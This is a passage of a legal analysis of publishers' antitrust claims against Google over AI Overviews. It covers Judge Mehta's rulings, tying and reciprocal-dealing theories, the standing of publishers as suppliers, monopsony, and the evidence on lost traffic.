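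If a court did find an agreement of this kind, it would cover less than Penske described. Publishers would have accepted the use of their pages in AI products in return for remaining eligible for a search listing, and Google would have made no commitment about visits. Penske defined what Google supplies as search referral traffic, which made it easier for Google to answer that it had never promised any.

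In the quoted parts of his reasoning, Mehta addresses the lack of a promise of visits. The published accounts don't report whether he considered the cases on unwilling compliance or separately addressed Penske's "combination" argument. The holding looks most open to criticism here, though he could reasonably have relied on *Colgate* and *Monsanto* to reject that argument too.

### Whether Section 2 avoids the problem

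In *Colgate*, the Supreme Court protected a company's freedom to choose its customers only "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly". Mehta had already found that Google unlawfully maintained one. If publishers can't show an agreement, it would seem natural for them to sue under Section 2 and treat Google's terms as something a monopolist did alone.

Penske brought its reciprocal dealing claim under both sections, but the claim still failed because reciprocal dealing, by definition, involves an exchange between two parties. A plaintiff who alleges that a monopolist violated Section 2 through an unlawful exchange must show that there was an exchange. A Section 2 claim could avoid this requirement only if it were based on other conduct.

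A tying claim is a closer fit, because it requires a condition but no agreement to exchange anything. Penske cited *Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020), in which Comcast allegedly shut cable companies out of regional exchanges for television advertising unless they hired Comcast to sell their ads. Two of the companies eventually hired Comcast. The appeals court wrote that their "ultimate decisions, after much financial pain" did not disprove an illegal tie, and it let the Section 2 claims proceed.

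Mehta also rejected this argument, because Google does not promise publishers any particular amount of traffic. According to Singh, Mehta noted that many factors determine how much traffic a site gets.

That answer is less persuasive for tying than for reciprocal dealing. A shop that sells raffle tickets only to people who buy a hat has tied the tickets to the hat, even though most tickets win nothing. Similarly, a publisher that blocks Googlebot loses nearly all its chance of visits from Google, so access to the traffic is conditional even if the amount is uncertain.

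Google has to read a page before it can list it, but it can list the page without feeding it to a model that writes a summary. Google could therefore defend the condition as part of how search works for indexing, but not for AI Overviews. A tying claim based on the listing, with AI use as the extra demand, would have addressed Mehta's objection about uncertain traffic more directly than the claims before him.

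The monopoly maintenance claim also needed no agreement, because it was brought under Section 2, but it failed too. Even a well-framed Section 2 claim would have to overcome Google's argument that it may refuse to deal on a publisher's terms, and would have to show harm to competition in a market where the publisher has standing to sue.

### Facts that could have made a difference

The most direct evidence of an agreement would have been a written term in a signed contract or an email to one publisher. If a Google manager had told Penske that its magazines would stay in Search only as long as it allowed AI use, and Penske had agreed, the complaint would have contained the kind of communication that Mehta found missing and would have met the test in *Monsanto*.

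Google's public statements came close to an agreement, but they weren't addressed to anyone in particular. In a 2020 post about a "fundamental fair exchange", Google described how crawling and free traffic benefit both sides. That is hard to reconcile with its lawyers' later description of the relationship as a "vague historical course of dealing", which Search Engine Journal reported from the August hearing. Still, the post set no terms and didn't commit Google to continuing the exchange. It also appeared about four years before AI Overviews, so at most it supports a bargain about ordinary search, which Google then changed.

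The internal documents from the government's case are stronger evidence that Google pressured publishers than that it promised them traffic. To fill the gap in its complaint, Penske needed a document showing that Google's staff saw traffic as something given in exchange for content, such as a discussion of how much traffic a publisher would have to get before it would accept AI Overviews.

Evidence of how publishers behaved might have helped too. In *Consolidated Foods*, Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result because of a pattern in the purchases. Most of the smaller processors, which needed Consolidated to get their goods into shops, shifted toward Gentry, while processors with famous brands, such as Armour and Swift, didn't depend on Consolidated and showed no consistent shift. Stewart inferred that reciprocity, whether "express or 'tacitly accommodative'", was the reason, even though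 many of the smaller processors' purchasing agents gave other explanations.

Publishers could offer a similar comparison. Singh notes that they can block other AI companies' crawlers without losing search traffic. If publishers block those crawlers but not Google's, that would be good evidence that they are giving in to Google's power over search. The evidence would be stronger if Google had lowered a site's ranking after the site restricted AI use, then restored it when the site lifted the restriction. Google would then have been enforcing terms, which is hard to explain as the ordinary working of a search engine.

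Penske had an unusual advantage for a plaintiff without discovery, because the government's case had already made many of Google's internal documents public. But the government was mainly investigating contracts with companies such as Apple, and had little reason to look for promises to publishers. Such promises may never have existed, possibly because of Google's dominance. A search engine that badly needed Penske's pages would have had to negotiate for them, which would have left a record, but Google could put its terms on a help page and leave publishers to decide whether they could risk refusing.

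## Are AI Overviews a separate product forced on publishers?

A tying claim requires a condition but not a promise of visits, so Penske could pursue one despite the missing agreement. But tying requires two separate products, so Penske had to show that Google supplies two when it puts an AI Overview above its links. Google says it supplies one, and Mehta agreed.

### Surgery and anesthesia

In its brief, Penske Media Corporation lists the four elements of a tying claim:

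1. The tying product and the tied product are separate.
2. The defendant has market power over the tying product.
3. Customers have no choice but to take the tied product from the defendant.
4. The tie forecloses a substantial volume of commerce, meaning that it closes that much business to others in the market for the tied product.

Google didn't contest its market power in search on this motion, but it disputed the other three.

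The first element is hard to apply because almost anything has parts that someone could sell separately. The Supreme Court's main guidance is *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital near New Orleans had given one firm of anesthesiologists the exclusive right to work in its operating rooms, and Edwin Hyde, an anesthesiologist it turned away, sued. The Court decided whether anesthesia was a separate product by looking at what customers wanted, though the hospital argued that it sold a single package of services. Patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anesthesiologist, who billed separately, so the Court held that anesthesia was a separate product. Four justices disagreed because nobody wants anesthesia without an operation. Hyde still lost, because 70% of the parish's patients went to other hospitals and this one lacked the power to force its anesthesiologists on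 patients.

Under this test, two products are separate if enough customers want to buy them separately that it is efficient to sell them that way. Courts look at whether customers have asked for them separately, whether competitors sell them separately, what sellers do in similar markets, and what the defendant did in the past.

The Court added a limit that matters for AI Overviews. A tie doesn't harm competition in the tied product if the customer wouldn't have bought that product from anyone, because no rival has lost a sale.

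### Windows and its browser

*United States v. Microsoft* (2001) considered how this test applies to software. The trial judge had found that Microsoft's tying of its Internet Explorer browser to Windows was illegal per se. The appeals court threw out that finding. It worried that the demand test is backward-looking. For example, when phone makers first added cameras, people were used to buying cameras separately, so the new phones would have looked like a tie.

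The court sent the claim back for a full inquiry under the rule of reason because ties in platform software "may produce efficiencies that courts have not previously encountered". It didn't decide that Windows and the browser were one product. The government then dropped the claim.

The court limited this approach to software that other companies' programs run on, which doesn't obviously describe a page of search results. Courts have since differed on how far to extend it. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), another appeals court applied similar reasoning to Apple's app store. In 2025, however, Judge Brinkema treated Google's advertising tie as illegal per se.

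### Two ties, two answers

Chegg and Penske alleged that Google ties search referral traffic to the supply of content for AI use. Penske alone also alleged that Google ties its search engine to AI Overviews, a condition imposed on people who search. According to Singh, Mehta rejected the first claim because Google promises no particular amount of traffic, and the second because he saw Search and its AI features as one integrated product. He had reached the same view in *Helena*, where, Press Gazette reports, he suggested that the Gemini chatbot would be a better candidate for a separate product, though still not a plausible one. Published accounts of the September ruling don't explain how he weighed the kinds of evidence courts use to decide whether products are separate.

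### The evidence for two products

Penske had a fair amount of evidence that people want search and AI answers separately. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude all began as ways to get an answer without a page of links, and Google offers Gemini separately too. Google also ran a search engine for about 25 years without AI Overviews, and the search engine DuckDuckGo lets users opt out of its AI features. More direct evidence comes from a survey cited in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Scott Morton, 2025), in which 36.6% of consumers said they would turn AI Overviews off if they could.

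Penske also relied on Mehta's remarks in the government's case, where he called generative AI products "a competitive threat" to traditional search engines and wrote that the two "are not completely interchangeable". But those remarks were about chatbots that compete with search, not AI features within it. Few people would call a phone's built-in camera a separate product just because standalone cameras compete with phones.

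A Munich court came closer to separating AI Overviews from search when it held Google liable for false statements about two publishers. Techdirt reports that the court treated an AI Overview as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results. That distinction helps determine who is liable for an error, but a tying claim under American law depends on whether customers want AI Overviews and search separately.

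Penske argued that whether products are separate is a question of fact, which a judge shouldn't decide on a motion to dismiss. One of the cases it cited in support, *Kaufman v. Time Warner* (2016), undercuts that argument. Cable customers said Time Warner had tied its cable boxes to its premium channels. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of their complaint, partly because they hadn't plausibly shown that the boxes and the channels were separate products. A box had to work with a particular company's signal, so customers couldn't simply buy one from someone else.

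### One query, one page

One argument that search and AI Overviews are a single product is that the user types one query and gets one page. Google writes the summary from the results of that search, so it couldn't produce the same AI Overview without searching first. Google has also put answers on the page for years. Singh and Scott Morton cite an analysis by Ethan Smith, who found that in about 80% of cases Google had shown a Featured Snippet before it introduced AI Overviews.

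Google added that other search companies also combine links with AI answers. If they do, this is a good argument, because a company without a monopoly can't force customers to take a bundle and presumably offers one because customers like it. Penske replied that the evidence was disputed and outside its complaint, and that several search engines offer no AI answers or let users avoid them.

The comparison with *Jefferson Parish* is probably the most damaging to Penske. Hyde's patients might have wanted the same hospital with a different anesthesiologist. Similarly, a user might want Google's links with Perplexity's summary above them, but Penske offered little evidence that such users exist. Users who would switch AI Overviews off show that there is demand for plain search, but if they don't want a summary from anyone, rival providers of summaries haven't lost them as customers.

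Penske responded by defining the tied market as online publishing. A user who reads an AI Overview might otherwise have read an article in *Variety*, so publishers do lose business. But this definition is hard to reconcile with Penske's use of ChatGPT as evidence that AI Overviews are a separate product. That comparison makes other AI companies the obvious rivals in the tied market, and it is much weaker evidence if the rivals are magazines. Penske could say that they all compete to inform people, but that would make the market enormous.

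Mehta could reasonably have let this claim go forward on the evidence in the complaint, to find out what users want. But his conclusion seems more natural for a summary that Google builds from each search.

### *Yelp v. Google*

Penske's most useful recent authority was *Yelp v. Google*, from the federal court for the Northern District of California. Yelp, which publishes reviews of restaurants and other local businesses, accused Google of designing its results page to push users toward Google's own local search product. In October 2025, the judge refused to dismiss Yelp's tying claim.

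Penske relied on the decision mainly to show that Google forces AI Overviews on users. A year before the ruling against Penske, Singh's *The Antitrust Case Against AI Overviews* called forcing the "trickier" part of a claim much like Penske's, because users can scroll past the summary. Some courts accept market power over the tying product as enough proof of forcing, while others ask whether the bundle was the customer's "only viable economic option".

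By Penske's account, the *Yelp* judge found two facts sufficient at this stage. First, Google's terms forbid users to modify its services, which suggests that they may not remove its local results from the page. Second, an appreciable number of users end their search after seeing those results, so they have already consumed the tied product "by design". Penske said that the same reasoning applied to AI Overviews, since more searches end without a click when an overview appears.

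The second inference is shaky, because someone who reads a summary and leaves may have had it forced on him or may have found exactly what he wanted. The click count is the same in both cases. Data on what users do when Google lets them turn the feature off would be much better evidence.

The products in *Yelp* also made the claim easier to argue. People choose among Yelp, Tripadvisor and Google when they look for a restaurant, so Yelp competes directly with the product it says Google forces on users. Penske had to argue that summaries on any subject compete with its magazines. The *Yelp* ruling didn't bind Mehta, and even if he had followed it on forcing, Penske would still have lost without a separate product. Published accounts don't report whether he discussed the ruling.

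### Singh's tie between two uses of content

In October 2026, Singh proposed basing the tying claim on the content Google takes from publishers instead of on the results page. She had set out the theory at length with Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist and former chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division. They treat content for indexing as one product and content for AI training and grounding as another, and they argue that Google takes the first only if it also gets the second.

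| Tie | Tying side | Tied side | Who faces the condition | Likely rivals on the tied side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chegg and Penske | Search referral traffic | Content for AI use | Publishers | Other AI companies seeking content |
| Penske alone | Google Search | AI Overviews | People who search | Publishers, according to Penske |
| Yelp | Google Search | Google's local search | People who search | Yelp and similar sites |
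| Singh | Content for indexing | Content for AI use | Publishers | Other AI companies seeking content |

This version avoids both of Mehta's objections. It doesn't matter how much traffic Google sends, because the condition applies to indexing. It also doesn't matter that users see a single page, because the two products are on the supply side. A baker may use flour and eggs in one cake, but nobody would say that flour and eggs are the same product. (Singh and Scott Morton reverse the labels in one passage and call indexing the tied service. Anyone who files this claim should fix that, given how the earlier ones failed.)

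The demand test also works better here, because AI companies pay for content that they don't use to run a general search engine. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) describes a collective that pays publishers for content used in AI search, which is close to a market in grounding alone. Google has its own "pay-per-value" license, which *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports it has been quietly expanding. Google will find it hard to maintain that AI use is just part of indexing while it pays some publishers for that use.

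Google has also considered separating the uses. In internal slides from April 2024 on controls for publishers, it labeled the option of changing nothing "likely unstable", Press Gazette reports. That October, the Justice Department suggested a similar separation, in which Google would have to let sites opt out of its AI products but stay in Search, according to Fortune (2024).

Publishers' behavior is less conclusive. Singh and Scott Morton cite a Reuters Institute study in which 79% of top American news organizations blocked OpenAI's crawlers, but only 36% blocked Google's AI use through Google-Extended. They attribute the gap to publishers' fear of losing search visibility. The study allowed for simpler explanations, such as that ChatGPT was better known and OpenAI's crawler came first. Singh and Scott Morton also infer that half of publishers opted out of Google's AI training, because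 honoring the opt-outs would have removed about 80 billion of 160 billion tokens (fragments of text that a model reads). But those tokens could have come from a much smaller share of publishers with very large sites.

### Problems with the new tie

Tying law normally concerns a seller that forces a buyer to take something extra. In Singh's version, Google is the buyer, and publishers must hand over the extra product. She and Scott Morton quote a Supreme Court definition of tying that refers to a party that agrees "to sell one product". They reasonably argue that a dominant buyer can do the same harm as a dominant seller, but that argument is about monopsony and goes beyond tying. They cite no close precedent for a buyer's tie of this kind.

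The nearest precedent may be *United States v. Griffith* (1948). A group of cinema companies owned the only theaters in some towns and faced competitors in others. They negotiated for films in all their towns together and won exclusive rights where they had competitors. The Supreme Court held that buyers may not use a monopoly in this way. But the cinema companies kept films from their rivals, while a publisher that gives Google an article can still license it to OpenAI.

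Google would also dispute where indexing ends and AI begins. It has used language models to help rank results since 2019, and it describes AI as integral to Search. Training seems easier to separate from indexing than grounding does, because Google doesn't need to train a chatbot on an article to list it. Singh might do better to plead training and grounding as separate ties.

The nosnippet tag also weakens the claim about grounding, because publishers could use it to stay in Google's index and out of AI Overviews. They had to accept AI Overviews only to keep a full listing, not to be indexed. Losing the full listing can still reduce traffic sharply. The German publisher Axel Springer recorded a 40% loss in 2014 after refusing Google free use of its snippets and images. The separate control that Google began testing in June 2026 would weaken the claim further wherever publishers can use it,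 though it also proves that Google can separate full search listings from AI Overviews.

The News Media Alliance (2025), a publishers' trade group, complained that Google, Bing and Brave all make their indexes available to AI companies for use in answer engines. If companies will pay for an index to ground AI answers, that is good evidence of separate demand. But Bing and Brave have no search monopoly, so Google could argue that passing indexed pages on for AI use is ordinary industry practice.

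Google might also argue that there is nothing for it to buy. *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper* (Southern, 2026) reports Google's position that copyright law allows training on the public web, with paid deals for specialized content. That wouldn't defeat the theory by itself, because publishers can sell access to their pages even if the buyer needs no copyright license, as long as its crawler follows their instructions to stay out.

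Singh and Scott Morton think Google would lose even under the rule of reason. That is optimistic given a finding they cite that, between 1999 and 2009, courts threw out 97% of rule-of-reason cases at the first stage, where the plaintiff must show harm to competition.

*Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field* (Jing, 2026) argues that rival AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta should sue instead. They would fit tying law better than Penske did, because they compete with Google for the tied product, and they could afford the case. But they would have to show that the tie makes content scarcer or more expensive for them, even though publishers that have lost traffic to Google may be more eager to sell. OpenAI would also have to complain that Google doesn't pay for material while arguing in the *New York Times* case that OpenAI itself may train on such material for free.

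## Were publishers harmed in a market that antitrust law protects?

Even with a signed agreement from Google, or proof that Google ties two products together, a publisher could lose for lack of antitrust standing. Mehta had already held in *Helena* that news publishers lack standing in the market for general search services, the market where he found that Google has an illegal monopoly. Penske and Singh both try to get around this problem by arguing that Google buys publishers' content and has the power to pay nothing for it.

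### Why a supplier usually can't sue

Anyone who sues in federal court must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused. An antitrust plaintiff must also show antitrust injury. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the Supreme Court limited damages to "injury of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent". Brunswick made bowling equipment and had taken over some bowling alleys that couldn't pay for it. Nearby alleys sued because they would have gained customers if the failing alleys had closed. Any loss they suffered came from more competition, so it didn't qualify.

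Judges usually apply this rule by asking which market lost competition and whether the plaintiff suffered its loss in that market. Customers and competitors often qualify, but suppliers usually don't. Suppose a supermarket chain illegally drives its only rival out of town, and a baker who sold bread to the rival loses half his sales. The chain harmed competition in selling groceries to shoppers. The shoppers can sue over higher prices, and the rival can sue over its lost business, but the baker usually can't. In *SAS of Puerto Rico v. Puerto Rico Telephone* (1995), a federal appeals court called the failed business in such a case "the immediate victim and the preferred plaintiff".

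This is hard on the baker, but the chain's conduct also hurt the rival's landlord, its staff and the mill that sold the baker his flour. Successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their losses. If everyone who supplied the rival, directly or indirectly, could sue, judges would have to sort out overlapping claims and estimate losses several steps removed from the violation.

The baker would have a much better claim if the two supermarkets had agreed to pay no more than a dollar a loaf. They would then have suppressed competition in the market where he sells his bread. In *Knevelbaard Dairies v. Kraft* (2000), an appeals court let milk producers sue cheese makers that had allegedly conspired to hold down the price of milk. Publishers therefore need to show that Google harmed competition to acquire their content, not only competition to serve people who search.

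### The *Helena* ruling

Helena World Chronicle publishes two news sites in Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers, based in Mississippi, publishes 22. They sued Google in 2023 on behalf of themselves and every American publisher of text-based online news that Google had indexed since November 2019. They alleged that 95% of publishers' visits from search engines came from Google. Emmerich's next-largest sources of search visits were DuckDuckGo, at 0.17%, and Brave, at 0.15%.

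In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of March 20, 2026, Mehta dismissed all five of their claims.

| What the publishers alleged | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|
| Google illegally maintained its monopoly in general search | They lacked antitrust standing |
| Google monopolized online news, or tried to | They did not plausibly show monopoly power |
| Google tied search traffic to the supply of news | They did not describe a tie |
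| Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and DeepMind harmed competition | They lacked standing in search, didn't show market power in news, and sued too late |
| Google and Apple colluded to keep Apple out of search | They lacked antitrust standing |

The publishers said they supplied Google with content for its index. They argued that they could have bargained with other search engines for better terms if search had been competitive.

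Mehta agreed that suppliers sometimes have standing, but he thought this argument put the publishers in the same position as the baker whose customer failed. The publishers themselves said that the lack of competition in search deprived rival search engines of scale and consumers of choice and quality. Their own losses were diverted readers, higher production costs and missing licensing fees, which they suffered as news publishers, in a different market from general search. Mehta also noted that they never really answered Google's argument on this point.

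The publishers also said they bought search traffic from Google. Mehta couldn't see how the traffic could be both what they bought and what Google paid them. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because in barter the same thing can be both. If a dentist fills a plumber's tooth in exchange for a sink repair, the plumber has bought dental work and also received it as payment.

Mehta's other, better reason was that the publishers alleged no facts showing that Google sells places in its organic results, whether for money or for content. He wrote that Google generally doesn't pay to crawl sites "in dollars or in kind with search traffic", and that sites make their pages available "in the hope" of visits. He also quoted the publishers' description of themselves as "unwitting suppliers", which fits badly with a claim that they had made a deal.

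The publishers might have avoided the standing problem by suing over online news, a market where they do compete. But they had to show that Google had monopoly power in that market or was close to getting it. They put Google's share at 66%, based on 767.8 billion visits to Google's sites and YouTube between March 2023 and March 2024.

Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful" because the figure counted visits with no connection to news. For example, he wrote, opening a Reddit thread about the best cookies in Washington would have counted as a visit to a news site. Nearly 12% of Google queries come from people trying to reach a particular site, and 20% are about products or services. The publishers also included visits to Google's Gemini chatbot, but left out readers who used the apps of newspapers and television networks. They replied that Google's lead was so large that it would dominate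 anyway, but Mehta was not sure that it would.

A better count would not have solved the problem, because the publishers had admitted that entering online news is relatively easy and that the country has at least 215 major outlets. A company usually can't control prices in a market that others can easily enter, even if its share is large.

The original tying claim alleged that Google supplied search traffic only to publishers that supplied news for republishing and AI training. In an ordinary tie, the customer takes the second product, but here the publishers supplied it, so Judge Mehta wrote that "if anything, it is Google who is 'buying'" the news. He saw the arrangement as a single exchange, which the leading antitrust treatise would call hard bargaining.

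That line is less helpful than it seems to anyone who wants to sue Google as a monopsonist. Mehta explained in a footnote that he was accepting the publishers' description of their own claim for the sake of argument. He had already found that they had not adequately alleged a purchase by either side. In another footnote, he doubted that the arrangement harmed competition at all, since Bing and DuckDuckGo could acquire the same news "just as Google does".

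### How Penske tried to avoid the supplier rule

Chegg and Penske told Mehta in May that their cases differed from *Helena*. Penske had filed its main brief five weeks before the *Helena* ruling, so the brief doesn't address it. But Google had already raised the supplier rule against Penske, and the brief shows how Penske would have distinguished its case from *Helena*.

The cases differ mainly in the markets the publishers alleged. In *Helena*, the publishers relied on markets for general search and online news. Penske Media Corporation also alleged a market for search referral traffic, another for the content that search engines index, and three more for content used in republishing, AI training and grounding. Penske could then argue that Google had underpaid it in markets where Penske was the seller.

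Penske also argued that Google's power as a seller of search and its power as a buyer of content are two sides of the same market, so its search monopoly also left publishers without other buyers for their pages. This is close to the *Helena* publishers' argument about bargaining with other search engines. It also shows that the supplier rule can rest on a fine distinction, because when a rival search engine fails, users lose an alternative and publishers lose a possible buyer. Mehta treated the publishers' loss as a side effect of the users' loss.

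Penske has a better argument when it complains about what Google itself pays. The case Mehta relied on most for the supplier rule, *West Penn Allegheny v. UPMC* (2010), partly supports that argument. A Pittsburgh hospital system accused its larger rival of conspiring with the area's dominant health insurer. The appeals court held that the hospitals couldn't recover for the loss of competition among insurers, but it let them sue over the low rates the insurer had paid them. Penske distinguished the case only by saying that the hospitals' injury and the harm to competition were in different markets.

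*West Penn* could also hurt Penske's case. The court said that a powerful buyer is generally free to bargain hard, and it allowed the claim because the insurer had allegedly set the low rates as part of a conspiracy. Penske has no conspiracy between Google and another buyer to point to, only its claim that Google forced publishers to accept its terms.

As a fallback, Penske cited *Blue Shield v. McCready* (1982). A patient's health plan refused to pay for her visits to a psychologist, and she alleged that the plan had conspired with psychiatrists to keep psychologists out of business. The Supreme Court let her sue because her injury was "inextricably intertwined" with the one meant for the psychologists. Penske says that Google's refusal to pay publishers is likewise how it gains an advantage over rivals that do pay. The comparison is reasonable, although McCready was a customer in the market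 that the alleged conspiracy targeted, whereas Penske supplies Google.

Penske overstated its case in claiming that no other plaintiff was better placed to sue. Rival search engines could sue over Google's monopoly, and AI companies could sue over the content Google gets for free. But Penske is right that none of them could claim the money Google should have paid Penske.

Published accounts of the September ruling don't report a holding on standing. Singh says the reciprocal dealing and tying claims failed for other reasons. If Mehta didn't decide standing, he left open whether a publisher can sue over underpayment in a market for AI content. Lack of standing may still be why the monopoly maintenance claim failed. No account gives a specific reason for that failure, but the claim concerned general search, so the *Helena* ruling applied to it directly.

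### How a dominant buyer harms sellers

Suppose apple growers will bring ten crates to market for every dollar of the price, and each crate is worth $15 to a juice maker. If many juice makers compete, they bid the price up to about $15, and the growers sell about 150 crates. If there is only one juice maker, it profits most by paying $7.50 a crate and buying 75. Offering $8 would bring in five more crates and earn it $35 on them, but it would also have to pay an extra $37.50 for the other 75. The growers therefore sell about half as many crates as they would under competition, at about half the price.

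The public therefore loses along with the growers, which is one reason antitrust law protects sellers from powerful buyers. Penske cites *United States v. Bertelsmann* (2022) as an example. Judge Florence Pan, sitting in the same court as Mehta, stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster, a competing book publisher. The government's case concerned authors whose books publishers expected to sell well, mostly those who could get advances of at least $250,000. The merged company would have had about half of that market. Pan found that it could pay authors less and would have reason to.

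*Bertelsmann* shows that a court can protect people who sell writing without first finding that readers would pay more for books. But Pan had an easier case than a judge would have with Google. Publishers pay advances and often bid against each other, so the parties could show how losing a bidder affects the price, whereas Google has never paid most websites for indexing. The merger would also have removed a competing buyer, while Google's condition leaves other buyers free to license the same article. The government brought the case, so no author had to prove antitrust standing.

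### Two versions of the claim against Google

Penske's evidence of monopsony is that Google pays publishers nothing and that no other buyer could replace it. Penske regards the worse terms that came with AI Overviews as a further price cut, even though the fee stayed at zero.

Singh and Scott Morton also describe Google's search monopoly and its power over publishers as two aspects of the same thing. But they write that Google's original use of publishers' pages to build an index "was not anticompetitive", because publishers got visits in return. In their account, Google then gradually worsened the terms. In 2004, it let advertisers bid on competitors' brand names, so a newspaper might have to buy an advertisement to keep readers who searched for its name. From 2006, answer boxes pushed ordinary links down the page, and by 2013 Google was showing advertisements that looked much like those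 links. AI Overviews then used publishers' content in new ways without any new payment.

This version is easier to defend because it doesn't require a court to condemn free indexing, which nearly every website accepts. It also includes two reasons why a dominant buyer is especially harmful here. Publishers are small and scattered, so few can hold out for better terms. And Google's rivals will find it harder to compete if Google gets content more cheaply than they do.

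The second reason is important because American law usually doesn't punish a monopolist just for charging high prices, or a dominant buyer just for paying low ones. Singh and Scott Morton discuss unfair prices as a separate theory for places such as the European Union. In the United States, a plaintiff needs to show that Google's terms exclude competitors.

They say rivals such as the search engines DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant can't get content on comparable terms. This argument is not very persuasive for indexing, since publishers also let small search engines index their pages for free. It is more persuasive for AI companies, whose crawlers a publisher can block without losing its place in Google Search.

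### Which market?

A monopsony claim needs a market in which Google is the dominant buyer, and neither of the obvious candidates is quite right.

Google's power in a market for content to index is clear from the search visits publishers get in return. A publisher that received 95% of its search visits from Google could hardly replace them with visits from Bing. But Google would look much less dominant if measured by the number of pages each search engine acquires, because several can copy the same article without using it up. Penske sensibly argues that the test is which buyers a seller could turn to. It cites *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), in which an appeals court accepted, at the pleading stage, a market for the services of professionals in the oil industry, even though some might have found jobs elsewhere.

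In a market for AI content, Google is one buyer among several. Penske therefore can't rely on Google's share of that market and must argue that Google uses its power over indexing to lower what it pays to use content for AI. A court would have to accept that there are two markets and that they are linked.

Jing describes what Google buys as "crawl access", meaning permission for its crawler to read a site. This is more precise than saying Google buys content, because Google doesn't acquire the articles and may not need a copyright license for every use. But it doesn't answer Mehta's objection in *Helena* that Google isn't buying anything when it copies pages their owners have left open.

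### What would Google pay if it had competition?

To calculate an underpayment, a court needs to know what the buyer would have paid in a competitive market. The price of an extra copy of an article is little help, because copying costs almost nothing and competition could push that price close to zero, even though someone has to pay for the reporting.

AI licensing deals are better evidence, but only of the price for AI use. Penske itself argues that content for indexing and content for training aren't interchangeable, so OpenAI's payments are weak evidence of the right price for indexing. The price of a license may also include an amount for avoiding a copyright suit, and Google's monopoly doesn't affect that amount. Grounding should be easier to price than training. Singh and Scott Morton point out that an AI company retrieves fresh material repeatedly, so a publisher can count the uses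 and charge for each.

The value of lost visits is harder to settle. Suppose an article once brought in 100 visits from Google, each worth two cents, so the publisher received $2 worth of traffic for letting Google index it. With AI Overviews, the article gets 60 visits, worth $1.20. Penske would argue that Google has cut its payment for indexing the article by 80 cents.

But a competitive search engine might have introduced AI answers too, since users seem to like them. If its summaries had reduced the visits to 70, the publisher would have received $1.40, and only 20 cents of the loss would be due to Google's monopoly. The publisher could add to those 20 cents whatever a competing search engine would have paid to use the article in its summaries. Under Penske's theory that payment is likely, but the complaint gives a court little basis for estimating it.

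### A zero price that is older than the monopoly

Search engines copied web pages without paying in the 1990s, when several competed and Google was new or didn't yet exist. Mehta found that Google had held more than 80% of the search market since at least 2009. The zero price therefore came before Google's dominance, and smaller search engines without any market power still pay nothing for indexing. This seriously weakens Penske's claim that the zero fee is itself a sign of monopsony.

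Singh and Scott Morton avoid most of the problem by accepting the original exchange. But some of the changes they complain about, including the brand-name advertisements of 2004, happened before 2009, the year by which the court found Google was dominant. Although Google may already have been dominant when it made those changes, they don't show that a monopoly made the terms worse.

The claim is strongest for AI use. Before generative AI, no other company was paying publishers for anything quite like training or grounding, so a zero price meant little. Other companies then began to pay and Google mostly didn't, and Google's power over search is a good explanation for the difference. Singh and Scott Morton found that Google had agreed to relatively few licenses, including ones with Reddit and Stack Overflow, a site for programmers.

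### The case for a government suit

The strongest legal reason for Singh's proposal of a government suit is that it would avoid the problem that defeated the newspapers in *Helena*. The government doesn't have to show an injury of its own, so a judge could not dismiss its case on the ground that publishers were the wrong people to bring it. The government would still have to prove harm to competition.

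In an earlier essay, Singh wrote that "private actions alone are insufficient" for a problem of this size. She argued that opening an investigation could make Google change its behavior or settle, even if a trial took years. She compared this to the government's suit against Microsoft in the 1990s. Microsoft feared that web browsers would replace Windows as the place where people used software, and Google faces a similar threat from AI answer engines. Singh wants the government to act before Google can extend its power in search to the technology that may replace search.

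The Justice Department has already shown some interest in the subject. In October 2024, it suggested an opt-out for publishers and said that Google's monopoly left them with "little to no bargaining power", according to Fortune. A new case could supply the evidence about publishers that Mehta found lacking when he refused to order an opt-out.

A government suit would not be quick, since the search case took about five years to reach a final judgment and is still on appeal. Publishers also wouldn't normally receive damages from a government suit, though it could help them bring their own suits. The Clayton Act pauses the four-year time limit for private claims while a related government case is pending, a rule Mehta mentioned in *Helena*.

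The government would also have to decide which remedy to seek. If it wanted Google to pay publishers, it would face the same difficulty over price. Singh and Scott Morton list rate-setting by a judge or regulator as a possible remedy. If the government asked only that Google get separate permission for AI use, the court would not have to set a price. But a small newspaper would still have little leverage negotiating with Google, so Singh and Scott Morton also consider letting publishers bargain together.

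## How much traffic AI Overviews take from websites

Any new case over AI Overviews would need evidence of harm to publishers, and there is far more now than when Penske sued in September 2025. The best evidence comes from a randomized experiment in early 2026, in which people clicked through to websites about 40% less often when an AI Overview appeared. Many searches produce no AI Overview, so the loss of clicks across all searches in the experiment works out at about 16%.

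### What Pew's panel clicked on

The most widely quoted figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew used tracking software to follow the browsing of 900 consenting American adults throughout March 2025. The participants ran 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the AI Overview in only 1% of visits. Together, these clicks come to about 9% of visits, roughly 40% lower than the 15% for pages without an AI Overview. People also stopped browsing altogether more often after a page with an AI Overview (26% of visits, compared with 16%).

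This gap doesn't prove that AI Overviews kept people from clicking, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of searches than for others. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced an AI Overview, compared with only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have meant to visit a website, unlike someone who types "facebook".

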